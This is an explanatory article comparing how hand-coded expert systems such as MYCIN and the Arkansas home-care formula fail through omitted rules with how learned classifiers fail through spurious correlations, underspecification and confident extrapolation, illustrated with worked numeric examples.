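# How hand-coded and learned AI systems fail: omitted rules and spurious correlations

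## Rule-based systems, learned systems and the contrast drawn between them

In artificial intelligence, brittleness is the tendency of a system that does well on one range of cases to do badly on cases just outside it. Programmers of the 1970s and 1980s encountered it in expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules that human specialists had supplied. Researchers now encounter it in trained models, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to examples. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines a brittle system of either kind as one that fails to produce reasonable outcomes, "or, in many cases, any outcomes at all", when a problem lies just beyond its expertise. Much of the comparison between hand-coded and learned systems depends on whether a user gets a wrong answer or no answer.

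### How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the procedure that uses it. The knowledge consists of facts and a rule base, which is a set of if-then rules. The procedure, called the inference engine, is a general program that applies the rules to the facts. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the earliest expert system was DENDRAL, which Stanford researchers began in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Buchanan, one of those researchers, recalls in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) that the early programs were closer to collections of "algorithms and tricks", and that their builders came to separate knowledge from method because they kept having to revise the knowledge.

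A toy rule base for a clinic might hold three rules:

- Rule A: if blood glucose is above 11 mmol/L, then the patient probably has diabetes.
- Rule B: if the patient probably has diabetes, then propose metformin (a common diabetes drug).
- Rule C: if the patient has impaired kidney function, then do not allow metformin.

Rules A and C follow examples in *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and Rule B joins them into a chain. For a patient with a glucose reading of 13 and healthy kidneys, the engine compares the if-part of each rule with the facts on record. Rule A matches, so the engine adds "probably has diabetes" to the record. That new fact satisfies Rule B, so the engine proposes metformin. Rule C does not match and has no effect.

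This is forward chaining, which works from data to conclusions, and DENDRAL used it. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial blood infections, used backward chaining, which starts from the question. To determine whether to give metformin, a backward-chaining engine finds a rule about metformin, Rule B, which depends on diabetes. It then finds a rule that concludes diabetes, Rule A, which depends on glucose. If the record has no glucose reading, the program prompts the user for one. Because it prompts only for information that its rules mention, the toy system would never request a list of allergies.

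MYCIN was much larger but worked on the same plan. Buchanan counts 450 rules, plus 500 to 1,000 stored facts, for example that the bacterium *E. coli* is gram-negative. The rules for meningitis dealt with about a dozen types of object and some 200 attributes. If a fact about the patient was unavailable, MYCIN inferred a best guess from the rest, and if too many were unavailable, it reported to the physician that it could not reach a reliable conclusion. Buchanan lists missing rules as a separate source of uncertainty from missing facts. The main remedy for missing rules was redundancy, because the absence of one line of reasoning does little damage when several others support the same conclusion.

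Rule bases also grew slowly. Buchanan cites an estimate of about two rules a week for one system, once its builders had found and corrected the errors, and says MYCIN's pace was comparable. INTERNIST, a diagnostic program, covered about 30 percent of internal medicine after a specialist and several colleagues had worked on it for more than ten years.

### How a learned classifier reaches a score

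A learned classifier sorts inputs into categories without anyone writing the rules. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, and a fitting procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers match most of the labels. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, writes that a program needs tens of thousands of similar images to recognise a tiger. It extracts mathematical relationships from them, many between edges where dark meets light, that correlate with the label "tiger".

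A very small version shows the arithmetic. Describe each photograph by two features, the share of it that is striped (x₁) and the share that is orange (x₂), each between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b start at arbitrary values. For each training photograph, the procedure compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a tiger and 0 for anything else, and changes each weight by a small multiple of (y − p)x. If a tiger photograph scores only 0.6, the error is 0.4, and the weights on the features prominent in that photograph go up. Training repeats this correction many thousands of times. The formula does not depend on why a feature appears with tigers, so if green foliage were a third feature, it could gain weight in the same way as stripes.

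Suppose the weights settle at 4 and 3, with b at −4. A new photograph with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8 gets s = 2 and p = 0.88, which people commonly read as 88 percent confidence that the animal is a tiger. That reading is at best as good as the match between new photographs and the training photographs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that learned systems depend strongly on the assumption that their inputs are independent draws from a single distribution. Here that is the training distribution, the mix of cases that supplied the examples.

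Modern neural networks do this on a much larger scale, and they learn the features as well as the weights. Large language models are neural networks that learn from passages of text and score the possible next words. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe what a system learns as a weighted combination of features whose weighting is commonly "inscrutable, or at least not intuitive".

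### Brittleness, operating envelopes and two ways to fail

"Brittle" had a more precise meaning in the expert-system years than it usually has now. In the lecture *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend "beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually failed to recognise their own limitations.

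Rule-based systems are awkward to extend. Medicine came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, for example, so someone would have had to add it by hand. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), another part of the same lecture, gives a deeper reason for the difficulty. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one, whereas a rule ties the fact to a single procedure. MYCIN's rules went from information about the patient to a recommended treatment. The doctors behind the rules had thought about what each treatment does, but the program contained none of that thinking, so it could not answer even a simple question such as what would happen if this patient got penicillin.

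McCarthy was ambivalent about the other defect, which was that MYCIN gave no indication of its limits. It scored better than practising physicians, and as well as specialists, under the same conditions. Some experts nevertheless told him that this defect made it nowhere near usable outside experiments. For a patient with cholera, for instance, it would recommend an antibiotic and nothing else. McCarthy suspected that this judgment came partly from programmers' low opinion of their users, since a physician who had read the documentation would know to look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment. Buchanan had already listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" as a characteristic of expert systems in general.

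Both describe a system's operating envelope, the range of cases in which its answers can be relied on. MYCIN's envelope covered certain infections, as medicine understood them when its builders stopped work. It left out much that a doctor takes for granted. McCarthy notes that the program could not represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death. An envelope depends on how the system performs, whether or not anyone has worked out what it is. A system can also accept inputs that fall outside its envelope.

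When a system goes wrong on a case outside the envelope, the failure may be visible or silent. In a visible failure, the output itself shows that the system has no basis for an answer. MYCIN replied to the name of a new bacterium with "unrecognized response", which nobody could mistake for medical advice. In a silent failure, the output looks like any other answer. Given a deckchair with orange stripes, for which both features are 1, the toy classifier returns a 0.95 probability of tiger, higher than it gave the real tiger. The distinction depends only on what the output shows at the time, so a crash is visible even if it is very expensive, and a failure is silent even if the harm it has done brings it to light months later.

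Engineers who study dependable computing make much the same division, between signalled and unsignalled failures. In machine learning, an unsignalled failure is usually called a "silent failure", which *ML-On-Rails* (2024) defines as producing outputs without errors or warnings, whether or not the input was valid. The term is now also used for failures of language models that act as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with other software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of failures in one such system, describes a kind of failure that only a system producing language can have. Every component in the pipeline was working, but it produced a fluent, punctual report of a crisis that did not exist. In that study, a person reading the output detected failures better than any other method.

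### The contrast as four claims

Writers who compare the two kinds of system tend to run several assertions together. Separated, they are these:

Claim 1: Hand-coded systems fail through gaps in their rules, and learned systems fail through wrong cues.

Claim 2: A gap shows itself when a case falls into it, and a wrong cue does not.

A person can read a rule-based system's rules to learn the range of conditions it can handle, whereas a learned system's range is implicit in its training data.

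Claim 4: Failures of learned systems are therefore harder to anticipate and to audit.

Mitchell (2021) gives the clearest statement of Claim 1, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In her account, expert systems were brittle because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on common-sense knowledge without being aware of it, and so never wrote it down. The result is an omitted rule, one that the task needs and the rule base lacks. Deep learning systems are brittle because they learn statistical associations that give correct answers on the training data, sometimes for the wrong reasons. An association that holds in the training data, but not for a reason that will keep holding in use, is a spurious correlation, and a system's reliance on one is a shortcut. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) similarly lists symbolic systems' trouble capturing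 exceptions and learning systems' lack of general principles such as causality. It reports that many authors regard the two sets of weaknesses as complementary.

Rabanser and colleagues are the main source for claim 2. They write that one might hope well-designed software would "fire off warnings" when it receives unexpected inputs, whereas machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". In their examples, a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, rejects a function that receives the wrong type of input, and other errors trigger a warning while the program is running. They also grant that ordinary software can, in the worst case, misbehave without alerting anyone. However, their comparison is with software in general and does not mention expert systems. Applying it to a rule base requires assuming that a missing rule behaves like an input of the wrong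 type, so that the engine stops or issues a warning when it reaches the gap.

Claim 3 is the oldest of the four. Buchanan made transparency one of three marks of an expert system, along with usefulness and high performance, and contrasted such systems with statistical pattern recognition, which worked well on many problems but whose algebra explained little to people familiar with the subject. King repeated the point in 2026, writing that an expert system reached its conclusions from identifiable knowledge by explicit steps, and that such systems "did not hallucinate". Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that an ordinary program does what it does because a person programmed it to, while generative AI systems are "grown", and nobody can say precisely why one of them produces the words it does.

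All three discuss explaining what a system does. Tracing a metformin proposal back through Rules B and A, for example, shows why this patient got this answer. Claim 3 also requires that a reader can learn from the envelope which patients the answer would be right for, including patients nobody has yet entered. The claim is compatible with Buchanan's remark that expert systems contained little knowledge of their own scope, because a person with all 450 rules on the desk can work out a program's limits even if the program contains no description of them.

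The usual evidence for Claim 4 is the state of knowledge about neural networks. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the sources of their brittleness were still not completely understood, despite extensive research. Koopman and Wagner warned developers of self-driving cars of an unknown and possibly significant chance that what a system had learned was brittle, partly because training data can contain accidental correlations. Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, thought that deep learning had kept the failings of the older systems "in a more obfuscated way". On this view, the two kinds of system differ more in how hidden their failings are than in what those failings are.

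The "therefore" in Claim 4 depends on the two claims before it. If gaps become apparent in use, people find many of a hand-coded system's faults simply by using it. If the envelope can be read, an examiner can look for the remaining faults before anyone runs into them. On this view, a learned system allows neither. But anticipating failures and auditing for them are different tasks, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other. To anticipate a failure is to foresee it before the system goes into use. An audit is a search for faults that the examiner was not told about, and it can happen at any time and draw on the system's past answers.

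## What happens when no rule covers a case

Contrary to Claim 2, a gap in a rule base may go unnoticed when a case falls into it. Whether anyone sees the gap depends on what the designers have the inference engine output when no rule matches, how broadly they word each rule, and what kind of rule is missing. The wording matters because a broad rule can match a case that its author never had in mind.

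### Three omissions in an invented pump monitor

Suppose an engineer writes a monitor for a water pump. When the pump is healthy, water leaves it at a pressure of about 5 bar, and its main bearing stays at about 60 °C. The rule base has two rules:

- Pressure rule: if the outlet pressure is below 3 bar, then report a low-pressure fault.
- Temperature rule: if the bearing temperature is above 80 °C, then report an overheating fault.

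One morning the pressure is 3.2 bar and the temperature is 78 °C. Debris has partly blocked the inlet, so the pump moves less water, which carries away less heat. An experienced operator wouldn't worry much about either reading alone, but would worry about both together. Neither rule matches, because each reading is just within its limit. The engineer can repair this missing case with a third rule, such as one that reports a possible blockage whenever the pressure is below 3.5 bar and the temperature is above 75 °C.

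On Sunday the operators switch the pump off for planned maintenance. The pressure falls to zero, the pressure rule matches, and the monitor reports a fault. A rule covers this case but gives the wrong result because it lacks the condition "unless a planned shutdown is in progress". This omission is a missing exception. If the monitor already logs planned shutdowns, the engineer can add the condition in a minute. If it has no access to the maintenance schedule, the engineer has to supply that information first, and the omission is also a missing variable.

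A month later a mounting works loose and the pump begins to shake badly. The pressure is still 5 bar and the temperature is still 60 °C. The monitor has no vibration sensor and neither rule covers vibration, so the pump's recorded data looks the same as a healthy pump's. Vibration is a missing variable, like the allergies left out of the toy clinic system. Rewording the two rules would not help. The engineer has to think of vibration first, then add a sensor, a threshold and a new rule.

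### Three policies for an unmatched case

The simplest policy is to admit the gap. The engine tries each rule, finds no match and outputs "no conclusion".

Another policy is to add a default rule, which gives the usual answer when no more specific rule applies. For the pump, it might be "schedule routine service in 30 days". That answer is sensible for most pumps on most days, and with it the engineer doesn't have to describe every way a pump can be healthy.

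Under the remaining policy, the engine concludes that there is no fault if it tries and fails to prove one. This is called negation as failure, and it is built into Prolog, a programming language many builders of expert systems used. It depends on the closed-world assumption, which is that every relevant truth is either on record or follows from the record by the rules. The assumption suits a railway timetable, because if no train is listed at 4:10, there is no train at 4:10. For a pump, it means assuming that low pressure and high temperature are the only ways a pump can fail. A NASA fault monitor once reported normal operation without having tested for it.

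A default rule and negation as failure can produce similar answers, but a default rule is written in the rule base, where a reader can find and change it. With negation as failure, the engine concludes "no fault" when it cannot prove a fault, and records that conclusion as a fact other rules can use. Suppose another rule speeds up the pump when demand for water is high and there is no fault. With the inlet half blocked, the engine fails to match the pressure and temperature rules, records "no fault", and speeds up a pump that is already short of water. The operator sees an ordinary command, two steps after the missing rule should have applied.

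The table applies each policy to each omission, using the original two rules.

| Omission | Report "no conclusion" | Apply a default rule | Treat no proof of a fault as "no fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing case: 3.2 bar and 78 °C, inlet partly blocked | "No conclusion" (visible) | "Routine service in 30 days" (silent) | "No fault" (silent) |
| Missing exception: 0 bar during a planned shutdown | "Low-pressure fault" (silent) | "Low-pressure fault" (silent) | "Low-pressure fault" (silent) |
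| Missing variable: heavy vibration at 5 bar and 60 °C | "No conclusion" (visible, but a healthy pump gets the same output) | "Routine service in 30 days" (silent) | "No fault" (silent) |

The middle row is the same in every column because the policies apply only when no rule matches, and the pressure rule matches during the shutdown. Although the resulting false alarm alerts the operator, it counts as a silent failure because it looks exactly like the alarm for a burst pipe. An operator who switched the pump off will dismiss it, relying on knowledge the monitor did not provide. If the alarm automatically starts a standby pump while someone is working on the pipes, nobody can dismiss it before the pump starts.

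The bottom-left cell is weaker than it looks. A healthy pump matches neither rule, so under this policy the monitor outputs "no conclusion" all day, and the operators will soon stop reading it. The natural remedy is to add a rule that reports "normal" when the pressure is between 4.5 and 5.5 bar and the temperature is between 50 and 70 °C. The blocked inlet then stands out, because "no conclusion" appears after weeks of "normal". But the shaking pump has a pressure of 5 bar and a temperature of 60 °C, so the monitor reports "normal" for it too. With the new rule, operators can notice a missing variable only when the readings the system does take are also unusual.

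A designer may have good reason to avoid "no conclusion" as an output, because it leaves the decision to a person and the pump room may be empty at night. A cautious default, such as stopping the pump whenever no rule applies, would prevent most of the damage from the blocked inlet. But the output would be an ordinary stop command, so nobody could tell from it that no rule had applied. The designer can fix this by labelling the answer as a default. The label would help with the missing case, but it would not appear on the false alarm during the shutdown, because a rule did apply there.

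### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN could reject an unfamiliar name or report that it had no reliable conclusion, so its builders had done much of what Claim 2 requires. But some gaps remained hidden, as McCarthy showed with a bacterium that MYCIN accepted.

MYCIN's whole recommendation for a patient with the cholera bacterium in the intestines was two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills mainly through loss of fluid and the urgent treatment is to replace it.

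Of the three kinds of omission, this is closest to a missing variable. MYCIN's rules did not represent death, so they could not account for how quickly the disease might kill the patient. MYCIN's two ways of declining to answer did not help, because the engine still had rules it could apply, along with an organism, a site and a drug.

In this respect, MYCIN was safer with a bacterium it did not cover at all than with one it half covered. It returned a refusal for a name it did not recognize, which would send the physician to another source. But when it recognized the bacterium and the disease needed more than an antibiotic, it still produced a prescription that looked complete.

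McCarthy's reply that a physician would know to look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment is a fair defence of MYCIN as a tool for doctors. It doesn't defend Claim 2, because the warning comes from the physician's training rather than MYCIN's output. The defence also works best for a disease as well known as cholera. People mostly consult an expert system on questions where it may contain knowledge they lack, which makes them least able to notice what it has left out.

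Tracing the advice back through the rules would not help the physician either. Each step from the tetracycline back to the organism would be correct, but the trace could not show that a rule about fluids was missing. Similarly, a trace of the pump monitor's false alarm would show only that the pressure was zero and that zero is less than three.

No patient came to harm from this advice. McCarthy was describing what the program would do, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

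### A diagnosis of lung cancer at 17

Another medical program, designed to explain fevers of unknown origin, made a different kind of mistake. The University of Texas teaching page *Interaction with Expert* describes the case of a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. The program ranked lung cancer first, with a certainty of 0.81, and the correct diagnosis, endocarditis (an infection of the inner lining of the heart), second.

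The physician working with the program's builders agreed that lung cancer was consistent with the symptoms, but objected that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. The rules leading from symptoms to cancer were reasonable but lacked an exception for age. Like the pressure rule during the shutdown, they matched when they should not have, so no policy for unmatched cases could have helped. The builders responded by adding rules that excluded certain cancers in young patients.

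These numbers were certainty factors, which run from −1 for "certainly not" to 1 for "certainly". A rule for young patients contributes a negative factor, and the strength of that factor matters. In later versions of MYCIN, the engine combined a positive factor x with a negative factor y as follows:

combined factor = (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

Suppose the fever program used the same formula. An age rule worth −0.9 would change the score for lung cancer from 0.81 to −0.09 / 0.19, or about −0.47, and remove it from consideration. An age rule worth −0.3 would lower the score only to 0.51 / 0.70, or about 0.73. Lung cancer would still come first, ahead of endocarditis, whose score the teaching page prints as 7, evidently meaning 0.7. An engineer can therefore add the right exception and still get the wrong answer if the rule's weight is too small. The page suggests letting the patient's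 age determine how strongly the program rules out lung cancer.

*Interaction with Expert* uses the case to illustrate that experts cannot tell a programmer all they know, but "quickly spot errors". That is encouraging for anyone building a rule base, and it may be part of the reason such systems have a reputation for failing openly. But an output of 0.81 for lung cancer looks the same whether the patient is 17 or 70. The physician recognised the mistake because they knew about cancer and were testing the program for mistakes. A tired junior doctor using the finished program might have missed the mistake and ordered a chest scan.

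### The Arkansas home-care formula

Arkansas used a set of rules to allocate home care to thousands of people, few of whom had any way to check them. Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays carers in the state to help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the scheme, says that it merged two older programmes into ARChoices in January 2016, and that the federal government approved the merger on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The tool was a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs.

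This was a hand-coded system. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm of this sort as an if-then operation that works like a flowchart. A nurse visited and asked 286 questions, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021). The formula used the answers and the person's diagnoses to choose a group. There were 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a factsheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented many of the recipients. Arkansas Online reported that most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who met special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding.

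Every path through the flowchart ended in a group with a set number of care hours, so the formula could not return "no conclusion". Someone whose needs the formula did not cover went into whichever group their other answers indicated and received that group's hours. This worked like a default rule, and the resulting allocation looked like any other. Until 2016 the nurse could have made up the difference, but under the new system the nurse still asked the questions and no longer set the hours. When Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, protested that her care was falling from eight hours a day to about four, the assessor replied, according to The Guardian, that this was what the computer was showing.

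Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy and whose parents care for him, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although Brown and colleagues note that his condition had not changed. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 hours to 35. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who fought the formula, said in a story carried by the local radio station KHOZ that about half of eligible recipients had their services cut. The state's own departmental review in May 2016 found cuts for 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas.

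Whether each of those 4,000 cuts was an error depends on what the formula was for. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed it, told The Guardian that it is meant to divide whatever money the state provides as fairly as possible, not to calculate how much care people need. By that standard, a severely disabled person can lose 24 hours of care a week while the formula works as intended. Recipients judged it by whether it met their needs, and by that standard almost any large cut with no change in health was a failure. Finding a missing rule would not settle this disagreement.

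A narrower complaint, about cerebral palsy and diabetes, does concern missing rules. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) says the vendor that turned the formula into software had "inadvertently failed to properly account for" the two conditions, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) traces the problem to the framework behind the software, which failed to identify the two conditions, and also reports several coding errors in the software.

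Legal Aid's factsheet fits The Markup's version better. It lists both conditions among the diagnoses that recipients should make sure the nurse knew about, which would be odd advice if the formula didn't include them. If that version is right, the written formula included both conditions, and the program left them out. Someone could have read the whole formula and wrongly concluded that the program gave cerebral palsy its proper weight. In that case, the fault was not the kind of expert oversight that Mitchell blames for brittleness. The result for the recipient was the same in both accounts, because the program assigned a group and a number of hours as though nothing were missing.

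According to the AI Now Institute, people discovered the errors only during litigation, after carefully examining the code and its technical documentation. An earlier sign of trouble came at a federal trial in October 2016, where, according to Legal Aid, the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. Comparing results this way is an effective check but a rare one, because it requires someone who can work out the right answer independently. The department had nobody who could do this. Legal Aid reports that the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of no one in the department who could explain it.

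The courts stopped the formula for other reasons. Ledgerwood won his administrative appeal because the state had not adequately explained the cut, and the federal judge found the same in Jacobs's case. The judgment, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, upheld her notice claims, dismissed her claim that the scheme lacked ascertainable standards, and contains nothing about a coding error. In May 2018 a state court barred the formula until the department adopted it properly, because the public notice of the rule had not described the change in method. Recipients could therefore defeat a cut without anyone establishing whether the number was right. Lawsuits exposed the errors mainly because they gave outsiders access to the code.

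Appeals might have caught such errors earlier if the people hearing them had been able to recognise a gap. Idaho had a similar budget tool, though it relied on flawed data as well as written rules. Officials there could raise a budget if a person's "health and safety" required it. In principle, this exception could cover any case the formula handled badly, but Brown and colleagues point out that nobody had defined the term. A lawyer for the recipients told The Markup that an official hearing an appeal would look at the system and say that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise. Brown and colleagues add that automated tools may stop an agency from asking follow-up questions, so a person has no opportunity to mention a relevant fact that the calculation leaves out.

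Several states still use related formulas. *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (KFF Health News, September 2026) summarises an NBC News report that nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities had their funding cut after the state adopted an assessment tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas formula. Ohio and Indiana are also introducing the tool. *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* (National Health Law Program, 2026) announces a lawsuit against Nebraska's system. The number of cuts is not enough to tell whether that system is missing a rule, and neither was the 47 percent figure in Arkansas.

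### The two conditions for a visible gap

For hand-coded systems, Claim 2 holds only if the designers included "no rule applies" as a possible output and the case falls outside every rule. Both conditions were met when a bacterium was new to MYCIN. The second was not met for the cholera patient or the 17-year-old, because rules matched each case and produced an answer. In Arkansas, the designers had not included a "no rule applies" output, so the system assigned a definite number of hours even to a person whom the rules described badly.

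The compiler in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison can reject an input of the wrong type because a programmer declared the right type beforehand. Programmers cannot do the same for an exception they have not thought of. Adding rules does not remove this difficulty. As a rule base grows, fewer cases fall outside all of its rules, and a case whose own rule was omitted is more likely to get an answer from another rule, as the loose mounting did once the pump monitor had a rule for "normal".

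## How learned systems come to rely on wrong cues and answer confidently outside their data

A learned classifier's formula turns any input into a score, so it gives an answer for a deckchair as well as for a tiger. Unlike a system of hand-coded rules, it never meets an input to which no rule applies. It can still go wrong in two different ways. Training can give weight to a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer, or an input can be so unlike the training examples that the learned weights can't be relied on to classify it.

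### A hospital tag and a clinical sign

*Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (Weiss, Har-Shalom and Shifman, 2025), an article for young readers, retells a well-known case in which a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on a hospital tag in the image. An invented version with round numbers shows why training leads a program to rely on such a tag rather than on the lungs.

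Suppose a developer collects 4,000 X-rays from two hospitals, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A cloudy patch in the lung is a real sign of the disease, and checking for it gives the right diagnosis for 85 percent of patients. One of the hospitals specialises in lung disease, so the hospital tag on each X-ray gives the right diagnosis for 95 percent. Errors from the two cues are independent, so the tag is no more likely to be wrong for a patient whose lung sign is misleading than for anyone else.

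| Clinical sign points to | Hospital tag points to | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 1,615 | 15 | Pneumonia, 99% confident |
| Pneumonia | No pneumonia | 85 | 285 | No pneumonia, 77% confident |
| No pneumonia | Pneumonia | 285 | 85 | Pneumonia, 77% confident |
| No pneumonia | No pneumonia | 15 | 1,615 | No pneumonia, 99% confident |

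Let x₁ stand for the sign and x₂ for the tag, each equal to 1 when it points to pneumonia and −1 when it does not. Fitting gives the classifier this score:

s = 1.73x₁ + 2.94x₂

Each weight is the log-odds that its cue is right. A cue that is right 85 times in 100 has odds of 85 to 15, and the natural logarithm of 85/15 is 1.73. The tag has odds of 95 to 5, which gives 2.94. Odds from independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. The fitting procedure reaches the same weights by repeated correction, because the corrections (y − p)x cancel out there over the 4,000 X-rays.

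Since 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the classifier follows the tag whenever the two cues conflict. When the sign points to pneumonia and the tag does not, s is −1.21 and p is 0.23, so the classifier is 77 percent confident that the patient is healthy. This matches the training data in the table, where 285 of the 370 patients with this combination of cues, or 77 percent, are healthy.

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Here the classifier would get 95 percent of the held-out X-rays right, with an average confidence of 95 percent, so the developer would see no sign of a problem. Suppose a third hospital then starts using it, and the tag there matches the diagnosis only half the time. Accuracy falls to 50 percent because the classifier's answers still follow the tag, but average confidence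 falls only to 88 percent. Using the sign alone would have given 85 percent accuracy at all three hospitals.

More X-rays from the first two hospitals would not help, because the weights are already the best possible for those hospitals. Removing the tag would make the classifier safer but lower its held-out test score from 95 to 85 percent, so a developer with no reason to suspect the tag would probably put it back.

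The classifier's confidence scores can give some warning of this failure, though. Suppose the third hospital accepts an answer only when the classifier is more than 90 percent confident. The classifier would then decline every X-ray on which the cues disagree, which is 18.5 percent of cases at the original hospitals and 50 percent at the new one. It would get 85 percent of the remaining X-rays at the new hospital right. Staff who knew the original rate would probably notice the increase. But this warning appears only if the classifier still gives the sign some weight. A classifier that used the tag alone would also score 95 percent on held-out data, and it would report 95 percent confidence for every patient at every hospital.

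Medical data contain many cues like the tag, because doctors' suspicions leave traces in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks were informative, partly because they reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph did not show. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will be used before anyone has drawn on the skin.

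Weiss and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of 14 medical tools, all of which relied on characteristics of the measuring equipment. For example, a clinic might X-ray patients with suspected coronavirus on a separate machine, so an image from that machine indicates a suspected case. The tools performed significantly worse when the researchers tested them at a new hospital.

Programs that identify animals in photographs can also rely on the background. In a 2022 study that Weiss and colleagues cite, image-description programs were right more than 80 percent of the time on ordinary pictures from the internet, but only 35 percent of the time after the researchers moved the object to a different background. Even a program trained on hundreds of millions of images used the background. A large, varied collection of images can break many accidental associations, but it would still mostly show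 camels in deserts, because that is where camels spend most of their time.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

If the developer in the pneumonia example trained fifty copies of the classifier, all fifty would have the same weights and the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because a model must use the wrong cue to get the best score on the training source. They argue that many failures come instead from underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data.

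A small change to the example makes it underspecified. Suppose the sign and the tag agree on every training X-ray, and both are right 95 percent of the time. Any two weights that add up to 2.94 then fit the data equally well. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each correction changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. One copy of the model might put almost all its weight on the sign and another almost all on the tag, and they would give the same answers on held-out data. At a hospital where the tag means nothing, the copy that relies on the sign would still be right 95 percent of the time, while the copy that relies on the tag would be right 50 percent of the time.

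D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in full-sized systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

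They also trained ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies varied more on this camera than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly identical confidence curves for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera, so finding one copy safe would have revealed little about the other.

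### High confidence far from the training data

In both versions of the pneumonia example, each cue takes values that appeared in the training data. A different fault occurs when a value is unlike any in that data. Suppose a classifier predicts a disease from one blood measurement, x, which is a real sign of the disease and not a shortcut. In the training data, x lies between −1 and 1 for every patient, and the fitted log-odds of disease are 2x.

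At x = 1, the edge of the data, the classifier is 88 percent confident that the patient has the disease. At x = 3 it is 99.8 percent confident, and at x = 10 its confidence is above 99.999 percent. Nobody in the training data had a value anywhere near 10. A reading that high could come from a very sick patient, a broken instrument, or a laboratory that reports in different units. The formula extends a straight line beyond the data, so confidence rises as x moves further from the evidence. This is confident extrapolation. Claim 1 is therefore incomplete, because a learned system can fail badly without any wrong cue.

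Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of neural networks answers confidently on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each class's score follows a straight-line formula.

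The proof takes almost any input and multiplies it by a larger and larger number α:

1. The growing input crosses from region to region. It can never return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. It must therefore enter a last region and stay there.
2. In that region the score for each class changes at a constant rate as α grows. One class has the highest rate, so its lead over the others keeps growing.
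3. The network's confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores. As the gaps grow without limit, confidence in the leading class approaches 100 percent.

The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit.

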